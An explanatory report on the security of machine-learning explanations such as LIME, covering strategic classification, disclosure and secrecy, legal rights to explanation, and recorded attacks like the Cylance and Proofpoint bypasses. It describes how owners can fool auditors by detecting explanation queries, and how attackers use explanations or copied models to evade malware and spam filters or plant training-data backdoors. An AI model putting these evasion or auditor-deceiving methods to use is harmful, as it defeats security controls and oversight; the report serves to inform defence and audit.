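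A model's owner can manipulate counterfactual explanations in a different way. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks trained to appear to require equally large changes from two groups in the Communities and Crime data. For one common method, the average change was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other. When the owner secretly made a small alteration to the second group's inputs, that group's average fell to 1.8. An auditor who didn't know about the alteration would see equal treatment.

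### LIME as audit evidence

If LIME gives race a large weight, that is still good evidence against the owner, who had no reason to make his model look worse than it is. A small weight is much weaker evidence in his favor if he stood to gain from it and could guess the auditor's method. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that the auditor doesn't need every explanation to be true, since a few that expose the sensitive feature are enough to justify a closer look.

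A much simpler check would have exposed the biased rules in these experiments. An auditor who had the COMPAS classifier's decisions on real defendants could count them by race and find that it labelled every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else. The switch can't hide this, because the owner wants the biased rule to apply to real people. A subtler bias would be harder to establish, since groups can have different outcomes even when a model ignores group membership. In that case, the auditor could take real records and change only the sensitive feature. These records would look much more realistic than LIME's, but the owner might still recognise some of them as altered.

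A gap between the surrogate model's prediction and the classifier's answer may also reveal the deception, because in these attacks the surrogate model describes the harmless rule while the classifier applies the biased one to the real record. With a random yes-or-no decoy, the two rules would disagree for about half of all defendants. An owner could avoid this by choosing a harmless rule that usually agrees with the biased one. A large gap can also have innocent causes, as with the message filter.

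All these checks treat the classifier as a black box. An auditor with access to the program could look for the switch in the code, but would find no separate switch if the owner had trained a single network to behave the same way.

Keeping explanations secret might hinder an outsider, but it does nothing about a dishonest owner. An auditor needs more access to the model and its data to find out that the answers he receives are false. Protecting a model from outsiders can also mislead an auditor. Carmichael and Scheirer note that an owner might disguise a model's behaviour to protect privacy or prevent copying. If the owner did so by giving false answers to artificial-looking rows, this would mislead a regulator using LIME just as effectively as if the owner had a bias to hide.

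## Theory and tests of withholding or blurring explanations

An owner worried about outsiders can keep explanations secret, release only part of them or add noise. Research on strategic classification, where people change their features to get a better decision, suggests that hiding the decision rule can make the owner's decisions less accurate. That research mostly concerns borrowers and job applicants, so its results only partly apply to attackers.

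### A game between an owner and an applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with school admissions. The number of books in a student's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it to select students, parents could buy books that no one reads. The paper models this as a game in which the owner publishes a classifier and the applicant, who knows it, can change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so an applicant who would be rejected will change their features if that gets them accepted and costs less than 2. The owner wants decisions that are correct for the applicants' original features.

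The owner can allow for the changes by raising the cut-off. Suppose applicants whose true score is at least 60 are qualified, and anyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. If the owner sets the cut-off at 70, everyone who starts at 60 or more can reach it and nobody else can. All the decisions are correct, although some qualified people had to make changes solely to reach the cut-off.

Hardt and colleagues give efficient ways to train such a classifier when the cost of a change has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, even approximating the best classifier is computationally intractable. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs that roughly reflected a spammer's lost revenue. For example, removing a link to malware had a high cost because the message then loses its purpose. Their classifier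 outperformed a standard support vector machine even when the spammers made few changes and the assumed costs were inaccurate.

### How secrecy can cause mistakes

Applicants who don't know a classifier's rule have to guess it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the classifier's error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule. The paper assumes the owner trains the classifier as if everyone knew it, then keeps it secret.

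In the example with the cut-off at 70, suppose applicants believe it is 68. Those who start between 60 and 68 raise their scores only to 68, and those at 68 or 69 do nothing because they think they have already passed. The owner then rejects every qualified applicant who started below 70, so a two-point error in the guess can change the decision for people across a ten-point range. If applicants instead believe the cut-off is 72, the damage is much smaller, because only those who start between 60 and 62 give up.

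Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people whose decisions change under secrecy is more than twice the classifier's error rate under full disclosure. For example, if that error rate is 5% and secrecy changes 12% of decisions, at most 5 percentage points of those changes can fix mistakes, so at least 7 must be new mistakes. The price can also be negative, if secrecy fixes more mistakes than it causes.

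They then simulated applicants using 20,222 loan records from the lending platform Prosper. Each applicant learned the rule from a sample of decisions about other people. Secrecy lowered the owner's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the samples were small, and still by about 4 points when each applicant had 4,096 examples. The simulated applicants followed the theory, so the experiment doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

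Secrecy may do more harm to an owner who makes decisions repeatedly. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that applicants see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the owner's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly applicants forget old classifiers. At γ = 0.9, the factor is about 10. In other cases, the factor is the largest number of different starting profiles that applicants can alter to look the same. The theorem assumes that some available classifier would be right about everyone if they responded to it, and that the owner is still learning which one. It covers only owners who don't randomise.

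### Releasing part of the rule

An owner can also partly disclose the classifier's rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) let the owner announce a set of possible rules that includes the real one. One way to do this is to name the features with the largest weights, which resembles publishing a LIME explanation. Cohen and colleagues argue that some information can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to imitate them.

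A simplified version of one of their examples has two kinds of applicant. Two thirds are qualified, and the real rule accepts their profile. The others are unqualified but can copy this profile at a cost of 0.75, and being accepted is worth 1 to them. If the unqualified applicants know the rule, they all copy the profile, and the owner classifies only the qualified two thirds correctly. If they think there is a 50% chance that the rule accepts the profile, the expected gain from copying it is 0.5, which is less than the cost, so they don't, and the owner classifies everyone correctly.

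*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) assumes more cautious applicants, who change their features only if every rule in the announced set would then accept them. On simulated data with two features, accuracy was 88.4% with full disclosure, 94.5% when the owner announced two possible rules and 99.2% with three. The data suited the method because the candidate rules together could separate the classes, while no single straight boundary could. Hiding only the cut-off has less effect and is equivalent to making every change harder. Across the paper's experiments, accuracy was typically higher with some ambiguity than with the maximum amount.

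LIME explanations are also partial disclosures, and acting on one can leave an applicant worse off. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) shows that a surrogate model is safe for applicants, whatever money or effort a change takes, only if it never exaggerates how much the change would improve their result, which LIME does not guarantee.

In one simulation, 100 people each had a single feature x and a score of x⁴ − x² + 1, where lower scores were better. Acting on a linear LIME approximation left 95% of them worse off once the cost of changing x was included. For example, someone at x = 1 has a score of 1, and the slope there is 2. If a change costs half the square of the distance moved, the best response to a straight line with that slope is to move to x = −1. The line predicts that the score will fall by 4 at a cost of 2, but the actual score at −1 is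 also 1, so the person ends up worse off by 2.

Nobody was worse off when the owner instead recommended a specific change and disclosed the score it would produce. This follows from the set-up, since people could see the true result and decline. Counterfactual explanations are recommendations of this kind. They protect applicants best, but Khouna and colleagues also used them to make exact copies of decision trees.

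### Attackers and applicants

In the loan example, secrecy is harmful because it causes qualified people to be rejected. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone who gets a different decision under secrecy would have been accepted if they had known the rule. If only spammers adapt to a spam filter, all of these people are spammers and should be rejected, so secrecy can't increase a fixed classifier's error rate and may reduce it. The result therefore supports telling borrowers how a lender decides, but not telling spammers how a mail filter works. Many services fall between these two cases, because honest newsletter senders also adjust their messages to get past filters.

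The partial-disclosure results depend on people being unwilling to take risks. Uncertainty about the rule can discourage a job applicant, who may have one interview and months of preparation to lose. Hikri and Rosenfeld's description of cautious applicants fits spammers particularly poorly, because a spammer can send a thousand versions of a message, keep the ones that get through and lose very little on the rest.

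The basic game fits attackers better than these extensions do. Static costs describe malware reasonably well, because adding an unused function call is easy and removing a permission the program needs is impractical. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that spam filtering motivated one of the first versions of the game, by Brückner and Scheffer, and extends the model to people who want different outcomes from the classifier. But Hardt and colleagues deliberately moved away from earlier games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, because a good college and a good student both benefit from an admission. That reason doesn't apply to spam, since a mail service and a spammer have no such common interest.

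### The arguments over disclosure

Those who see explanations as a security risk argue that each one gives outsiders information that a label alone would not. *XRand* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) calls releasing this information "a perilous prospect" and cites attacks that use it to copy models, identify training records and plant backdoors. On this view, a model's owner should weigh the benefit of an explanation against the attacks it makes easier, and reveal no more than the reader needs.

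Hardt and colleagues write that "secrecy is not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often learn the rule from its decisions. Ghalme and colleagues mention a German project that collected data from volunteers to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit-scoring method. An attacker who can query a classifier can run LIME on it without the owner's help, or on a model he has trained himself.

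The disagreement is largely about how much an explanation adds to what an attacker can already learn, so the case for secrecy is strongest when a service returns only labels and limits queries. Hardt and colleagues themselves accept that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well.

Withholding explanations may also take more information away from honest applicants than from determined attackers. An attacker has a reason to make 5,000 queries to get an explanation and the skill to do it, while a rejected borrower usually has neither. In the loan simulation, people who could see few other applicants' decisions did worst under secrecy.

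### Shorter lists and coarser intervals

The easiest way to restrict an explanation is to show fewer features. Dropping some features hardly changes the weights of the others, so a shorter explanation is just as accurate about the features it includes.

Two experiments suggest that cutting LIME's list from ten features to five would leave an attacker with much of what he needs, though neither tested this defence. Rosenberg and colleagues' attacker changed only a few features per file, and reversing LIME's top five changed most of the labels in Fan and colleagues' oldest malware collection. An attacker could also see more features by submitting different inputs.

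Coarser intervals can even make an explanation more useful to an attacker. In the earlier linear filter, each link added 0.02 to the score, and a message with between 3 and 8 links got a weight of zero for links. Suppose the owner merges the four intervals into two, "links ≤ 3" and "links > 3", and LIME's draws average 1.25 links in the lower one and 8.75 in the upper. The same message now gets a weight of 0.02 × 7.5, or +0.15, from which a spammer can correctly conclude that removing links would lower the score.

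The merged feature has no middle interval, so opposite effects no longer cancel out. Merging intervals hides two of the three quartiles, which helps an owner protect the reference table, but it is a poor defence against evasion.

### Adding noise

If the owner adds fresh random noise to every explanation, an attacker can request the same explanation repeatedly and average out the noise. The noise that Oksuz and colleagues tested also failed to stop AUTOLYCUS, which trains its copy of the target model on that model's labels.

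XRand is more selective. It uses local differential privacy, which requires that no output be more than e^ε times as likely for one input as for any other, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

Nguyen and colleagues designed XRand to stop an attack that Severi and colleagues developed against malware detectors trained partly on files submitted by users. The attacker requests SHAP explanations for many files and adds them up to find the features that most strongly suggest a harmless program. He then plants a combination of these features in harmless files and submits them as training data. The retrained detector associates the combination with harmless programs and misses malware that contains it.

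XRand makes the same ranking from the owner's data and randomly swaps some of the top features with features from the next 50 places, favouring swaps that reduce the explanations' fit only slightly. It then adjusts each individual explanation just enough to match the new ranking. The swaps are permanent, so requesting more explanations doesn't average them out.

When 1% of the training data was poisoned, XRand at ε = 1 reduced the attack's success rate against a LightGBM detector from 77.8% to 10.2%. Against a neural network, the rate fell to 5.3% at ε = 10. The formal guarantee is very weak at that setting, because e^10 is about 22,000, so the low success rate is stronger evidence about this attack than about attackers in general.

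To test whether XRand made explanations less faithful, Nguyen and colleagues deleted the 20% of features that each explanation ranked highest and recorded how much the detector's score changed. Explanations with XRand did about as well as ordinary SHAP at ε = 1 and ε = 10. But the detector used 2,351 features, so the test deleted about 470. XRand swaps features within roughly the first 60 or 70 places of the overall ranking. Most of the swapped features would probably have been deleted either way, so the test could easily miss a change that matters to someone who reads only the top ten features.

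The experiment used SHAP and a poisoning attack, so it is only indirect evidence about LIME and evasion. An attacker trying to disguise malware also wants to know which features look harmless, and XRand might mislead him in the same way. XRand would not affect an attacker who computes his own explanations.

### Limiting queries

A query limit slows an attacker who computes explanations by querying the classifier. At 100 queries a day, one LIME explanation with the default 5,000 samples would take 50 days. But if the service attaches an explanation to every answer, the attacker gets 100 explanations a day. An owner who relies on a query limit therefore needs a much lower limit for explanations than for ordinary answers.

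Attackers can get around a limit by opening several accounts or sharing results. A limit also does little to stop attackers who work mainly on their own detectors.

Query limits don't make explanations less faithful, but they make independent checks harder. An auditor who runs LIME needs as many queries as an attacker does. The classifier's owner could give auditors a separate allowance, although a dishonest owner would then know which queries came from auditors.

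### Training the classifier to expect changes

The owner can instead make the classifier less vulnerable to people who know how it works. Hardt and colleagues do this by raising the threshold for acceptance to allow for the changes they expect people to make to their features. In the Prosper experiment, an ordinary linear classifier was 84% accurate when nobody changed their features. A classifier trained with Hardt and colleagues' method was almost as accurate when every simulated applicant knew the rule and responded to it.

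The benefit was larger on Hikri and Rosenfeld's simulated data. Once people had responded, accuracy was 62.9% with ordinary training and 88.4% with training that anticipated the responses. With this defence, the owner doesn't have to hide or distort anything, so an explanation can be as faithful as LIME allows.

The higher standard hurts honest people. The second classifier's only remaining mistakes were rejecting qualified applicants, and others had to spend resources to meet the standard. For a spam filter, a higher standard sends more legitimate mail to the spam folder. The method also relies on a reasonable estimate of how much people can spend on changes, and an attacker who expects a large profit may spend far more than the owner assumed.

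An owner could apply the same idea by retraining the classifier on malicious examples in which the features that explanations expose have been altered. The classifier might then rely on evidence that is harder to fake, or it might only shift to another feature that is easy to fake. Running LIME on the retrained classifier would help the owner find out which, but attacking it again would be a better test.

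### Explanations as a tool for the defender

Developers can use LIME to look for fragile features before an attacker does. They can explain a sample of correctly detected malware, pick out the heavily weighted features that an attacker could easily change, and measure how many files evade detection when those features change.

Amich and Eshete proposed their analysis partly for this purpose, since it shows which features and inputs are most sensitive to an attack. Their results also show why developers should test with guided attacks. A developer who had tested the LightGBM detector with only the unguided attack would have thought it about twice as robust as it was.

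Removing a fragile feature can lower the score on ordinary test data, as it did with Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, without making the classifier worse on new inputs.

Explanations might also help a deployed system recognise altered inputs. After Amich and Eshete's unguided attacks, many of the changed features still pointed towards the correct label. A file that the detector calls harmless might therefore need further checking if many of its features point towards "malicious". Amich and Eshete diagnosed attacks but didn't test this kind of check, which would also have to avoid flagging harmless programs with a few suspicious features.

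LIME's intervals would make this alarm miss some changes, such as the deleted link in the message-filter example, which left the explanation unchanged. Sampling noise also causes false alarms, because an ordinary input can get an unusual explanation by chance. Explaining a million messages a day would take 5 billion evaluations at the default setting, so a service could probably check only messages that already seemed suspicious.

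An attacker who knows about the alarm can try to keep the explanation normal. Pachl and colleagues describe attacks that change a model's prediction while leaving its explanation nearly the same. They found that most attacks that manipulate explanations require knowing the model's internals, so an alarm might still catch attackers who have only black-box access.

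## Deployed systems: who receives explanations and what attacks are on record

Most of the attacks described so far need an explanation, which either the target supplies or the attacker computes. In deployed systems, who receives explanations depends on how the owner sets up the service and what the law entitles people to know. The best-documented disclosures from security products were scores and log entries that the vendors intended for their customers.

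### Cloud platforms and their customers

Many organisations build classifiers on platforms rented from large technology companies. *AUTOLYCUS* names Azure Machine Learning, IBM's Watson Machine Learning, Amazon SageMaker and Google Cloud as platforms that use LIME and SHAP. It doesn't specify which platforms use which method, so the list is stronger evidence that explanation tools are common than that LIME itself is common.

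The customer of a platform that offers explanation tools is usually the organisation that owns the model. If a bank runs such a tool on its own credit model, the output goes to the bank, which decides whether borrowers see any of it. The AUTOLYCUS attack assumes instead that everyone who submits a query gets an explanation. A company that sells predictions might well work this way, but the presence of an explanation tool on a platform doesn't show that customers share its output with outsiders.

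The paper also reproduces a LIME chart for its crop data, with the probability of each class on the left, the weighted intervals in the middle and the input's actual values on the right. An owner who forwarded this chart unchanged would reveal the class probabilities even if the service otherwise returned only labels, and those probabilities could be more useful to an attacker than the weights.

### Security analysts

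*Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 studies by who would use the explanations. These were model users, such as an analyst who wants to know why a detector flagged a file, model designers, and adversaries.

The most common aim was to help model users, at 58% of the work. Researchers ran user studies in only 14% of cases, and Nadeem and colleagues conclude that many of these tools were designed with little understanding of how they would fit into an analyst's work. The figures describe published research, so they don't measure how many analysts use explanations or what analysts think of them.

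Analysts do have reasons to want explanations. According to the review, courts don't accept a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it relates to the case, and the security industry has been slow to adopt machine-learning systems because they are opaque.

Nadeem and colleagues also worry about adversaries, and they criticize some papers for exposing explanations meant for users and designers to attackers as well. A malware author would read an explanation much as a malware analyst would, but with the opposite intention, so the system's owner has to take special care to limit who receives it. That is difficult with a commercial security product because the malware author can often buy a copy.

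### A refused phone contract

The law gives some people a right to an explanation even if the system's owner doesn't want to give one. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information indicating that her credit was very good and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

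An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, and a second court had to work out what exactly the company owed her. It appointed an expert, whose demands appear in the full judgment on BAILII, an online library of case law. The expert wanted the company to disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
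- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the precise intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

Unlike LIME's quartiles, the edges of these intervals are the scoring rule's real thresholds.

The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled that this gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their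 data the company used and how.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

The Court also addressed the mismatch between the good credit standing in the company's information and the refusal. If the actual assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, the company must explain the difference. The judgment doesn't establish what caused the mismatch or show that the company meant to deceive anyone, but it does document a case in which the account someone received of an automated decision didn't fit the decision.

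### Would a LIME explanation be enough?

The Court didn't rule on LIME or any other specific method, but a LIME explanation partly meets its general test. It is short, it names features, and a lender could easily turn "missed payments > 2.00" into a plain sentence.

LIME is weaker at showing which data the lender used. A short list of features may leave out many that the credit model uses, and an applicant who sees a weight near zero could wrongly conclude that the feature played no part.

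The requirement to describe what the owner "actually applied" is even harder to meet. In the message-filter example, LIME gave the links almost no weight, although deleting one would have reversed the decision. If a lender's LIME explanation treated missed payments the same way, it would seriously mislead the applicant about why she was refused.

LIME also doesn't show what would have happened if the data had been different, which is what the Court suggested explaining. The lender can find that out by submitting altered versions of the application to its own model. It could use LIME to pick which features to change, test the changes, and report only those that alter the decision. Such an explanation would probably be much closer to what the Court had in mind than a list of weights.

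It might also be more useful to someone copying the model, because it would be a counterfactual explanation, the kind that Khouna and colleagues' attack used. The law may therefore push owners away from LIME and towards explanations that reveal more about the decision boundary. A lender could hide the exact boundary by naming a round income figure somewhat above the true cut-off. It would still be true that this income would have been enough, but the applicant would aim higher than she needs to.

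### Trade secrets, fraud and policing

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

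An owner therefore can't withhold all explanations on the ground that competitors might learn from them. But the owner doesn't have to give everything to the applicant, who could make it public.

A dishonest owner of a black-box classifier can learn to recognise the artificial rows that LIME sends to it. A data-protection authority doesn't have to rely on those rows, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its tasks. Its staff have a duty of professional secrecy.

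The case was about secrets, so an owner who fears that explanations will help fraudsters needs a different legal ground. The GDPR lets EU or national legislation restrict the right of access for certain purposes, including preventing and detecting crime. A company can't create such an exception itself by calling its classifier a fraud detector. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and must respect the essence of the right. Legislators can also allow an organisation not to tell people about the restriction if telling them would defeat its purpose.

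The right also covers only decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A refused loan can qualify, but a newsletter sent to the spam folder usually won't, and a malware detector classifies files rather than people. The makers of the classifiers that researchers attack most often are therefore under little pressure from this law to explain anything to people who might evade those classifiers.

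### The EU AI Act and US lenders

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Neither article prescribes a method. A bank might use LIME as one of its internal tools under Article 13, since its staff can learn what the weights mean. LIME is less suited to Article 86, for much the same reasons as under the GDPR.

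An amendment known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III.

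White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III, which includes Article 13. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so a delay to Chapter III doesn't by itself change its date. But the right in Article 86 applies to decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, and the rules for those systems don't start until December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

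Annex III covers systems that assess a person's creditworthiness but makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. A bank's lending model can therefore come under the high-risk rules while its fraud detector, which has more determined adversaries, does not.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, so a lender that copied them from a LIME list would need to check that the list was right. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. A reason such as "length of employment" names a feature without giving a weight or interval, so an attacker learns less from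 it than from a LIME explanation.

### Cylance's logs

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a public database of attacks on AI systems. It includes two case studies in which scores or logs from a security product helped researchers defeat the product's classifier. Neither case study mentions LIME.

The first case, from 2019, involves Cylance, whose antivirus software used a neural network to recognise malware. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber had the software and read the company's patents and public talks. They switched on the software's detailed logging, which showed how it scored a file's reputation. From this they worked out which attributes of a file counted for or against it. They also found a second model whose favourable ratings overrode the first model's. They got the product to accept malware by adding material typical of trusted files.

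Estimates of the success rate vary. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the researchers' claim that the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would need little effort to find a version that worked, without rewriting the malware.

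This is the closest case in these records to an attack that used a published explanation. The logs linked attributes of a file to its score, as LIME's weights do, though they came from the product's own calculations rather than from a surrogate model. It isn't clear how much the logs helped, because the researchers could also test as many files as they liked on their own copy of the software and had already learned a good deal from the patents and talks.

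Cylance released a patch within three days of the publication and called the problem "fully remediated". The patch added controls against tampering, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected it to stop the specific strings the researchers had used from working and to make similar tricks harder to find, but thought an attacker could almost certainly still fool the model using the remaining features. It also thought the researchers' method of recovering features would probably work on other machine-learning security products.

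It advised developers to keep using signatures, rules and other traditional methods alongside machine learning, and to test their classifiers with publicly available attack toolkits. It didn't suggest that hiding the logs would be enough.

### Proofpoint's e-mail headers

The second case, also from 2019, involves Proofpoint, which filters e-mail for organisations. Its product wrote scores into message headers. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many e-mails through the system, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of its model. Then they searched the copy for influential words.

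Words with good scores included "calculation", "asset" and "tyson", while "software" and "unsub" had bad ones. "Tyson" has no obvious connection to whether a message is safe, and its good score may well have been an accident of the training data, like "george" in Spambase. According to MITRE, the researchers used what they had learned to write malicious e-mails that got favourable scores from the real system and so bypassed it.

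Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much this mattered. The company says the score the researchers copied is an intermediate figure that its product doesn't use directly to block spam. Most of its customers also had a newer filter that updates continuously and separately for each recipient, which would make a copy go out of date. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes. It rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

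A vendor has an interest in playing down such a report. But MITRE's record doesn't include how many malicious e-mails reached an inbox, so the case is good evidence that outsiders could learn what the scoring engine rated favourably, and weaker evidence that they could get past a typical customer's defences.

The researchers started with much less information than a LIME explanation provides. Each header gave them scores for a whole message but didn't show which words were responsible, so they trained a copy of the filter to recover the influence of words. The copy gave them general knowledge of how the filter behaved, which was also the more useful kind of knowledge in the hotel-review experiment.

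The headers existed because customers wanted to see how the product had scored their mail. They reached outsiders when a customer's mail server bounced messages sent to addresses that didn't exist. Proofpoint recommended rejecting such messages earlier, and told customers they could also remove the header without making the product less effective. Customers would lose almost nothing by removing it, since it was mainly a convenience for administrators. A rejected loan applicant, however, may need the explanation that a lender withholds.

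### Attacks that needed less

MITRE's database also records an attack carried out with even less information. A team at Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detectors, which extracts features on the user's computer and sends them to a classifier in the cloud. The team studied the part on the computer and learned which features the classifier received, but not its weights. They then used the detector to label a collection of files and trained a copy on them. Most of the files that they altered to fool the copy also evaded the real detector.

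Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, copied commercial translation services by collecting their translations, then used the copies to find inputs that made Google Translate and Systran produce wrong or vulgar text. Translation is very different from classifying a row of numbers, but this shows that attackers can copy a product in public use and transfer attacks from the copy to the original without access to any explanations.

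MITRE files all four of these cases as exercises, which means researchers carried them out. It uses a separate label, "incident", for events such as real crimes, some of which required very little knowledge of the model. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California by getting past an automated identity check. He put photographs of himself in wigs on forged driving licences and wore the same wigs in the selfies he submitted. Dozens of the claims succeeded, and he received at least $3.4 million. In China, two people got into a local government's tax system by feeding artificial video to its face-recognition service. They set up a shell company, sent invoices through the system to supposed clients and fraudulently collected $77 million. MITRE's accounts of these two crimes describe the use of stolen identities and fake images, but not of model explanations.

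Criminal use of LIME would be hard to recognise from records like these. An attacker who runs LIME on their own model sends nothing to the target until the finished file or message. An attacker who runs it on the target leaves thousands of strange queries in the target's logs, but the logs don't show which program generated them, and other black-box attacks also send unusual inputs in bulk. If the service supplies the explanations, the attacker's requests may look like those of a curious customer. Victims may also never publish what they find.

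A lack of reported cases would therefore be very weak evidence about attackers who work on their own models. It would be stronger evidence that criminals don't often run LIME on closely monitored services, because somebody would probably notice the queries.
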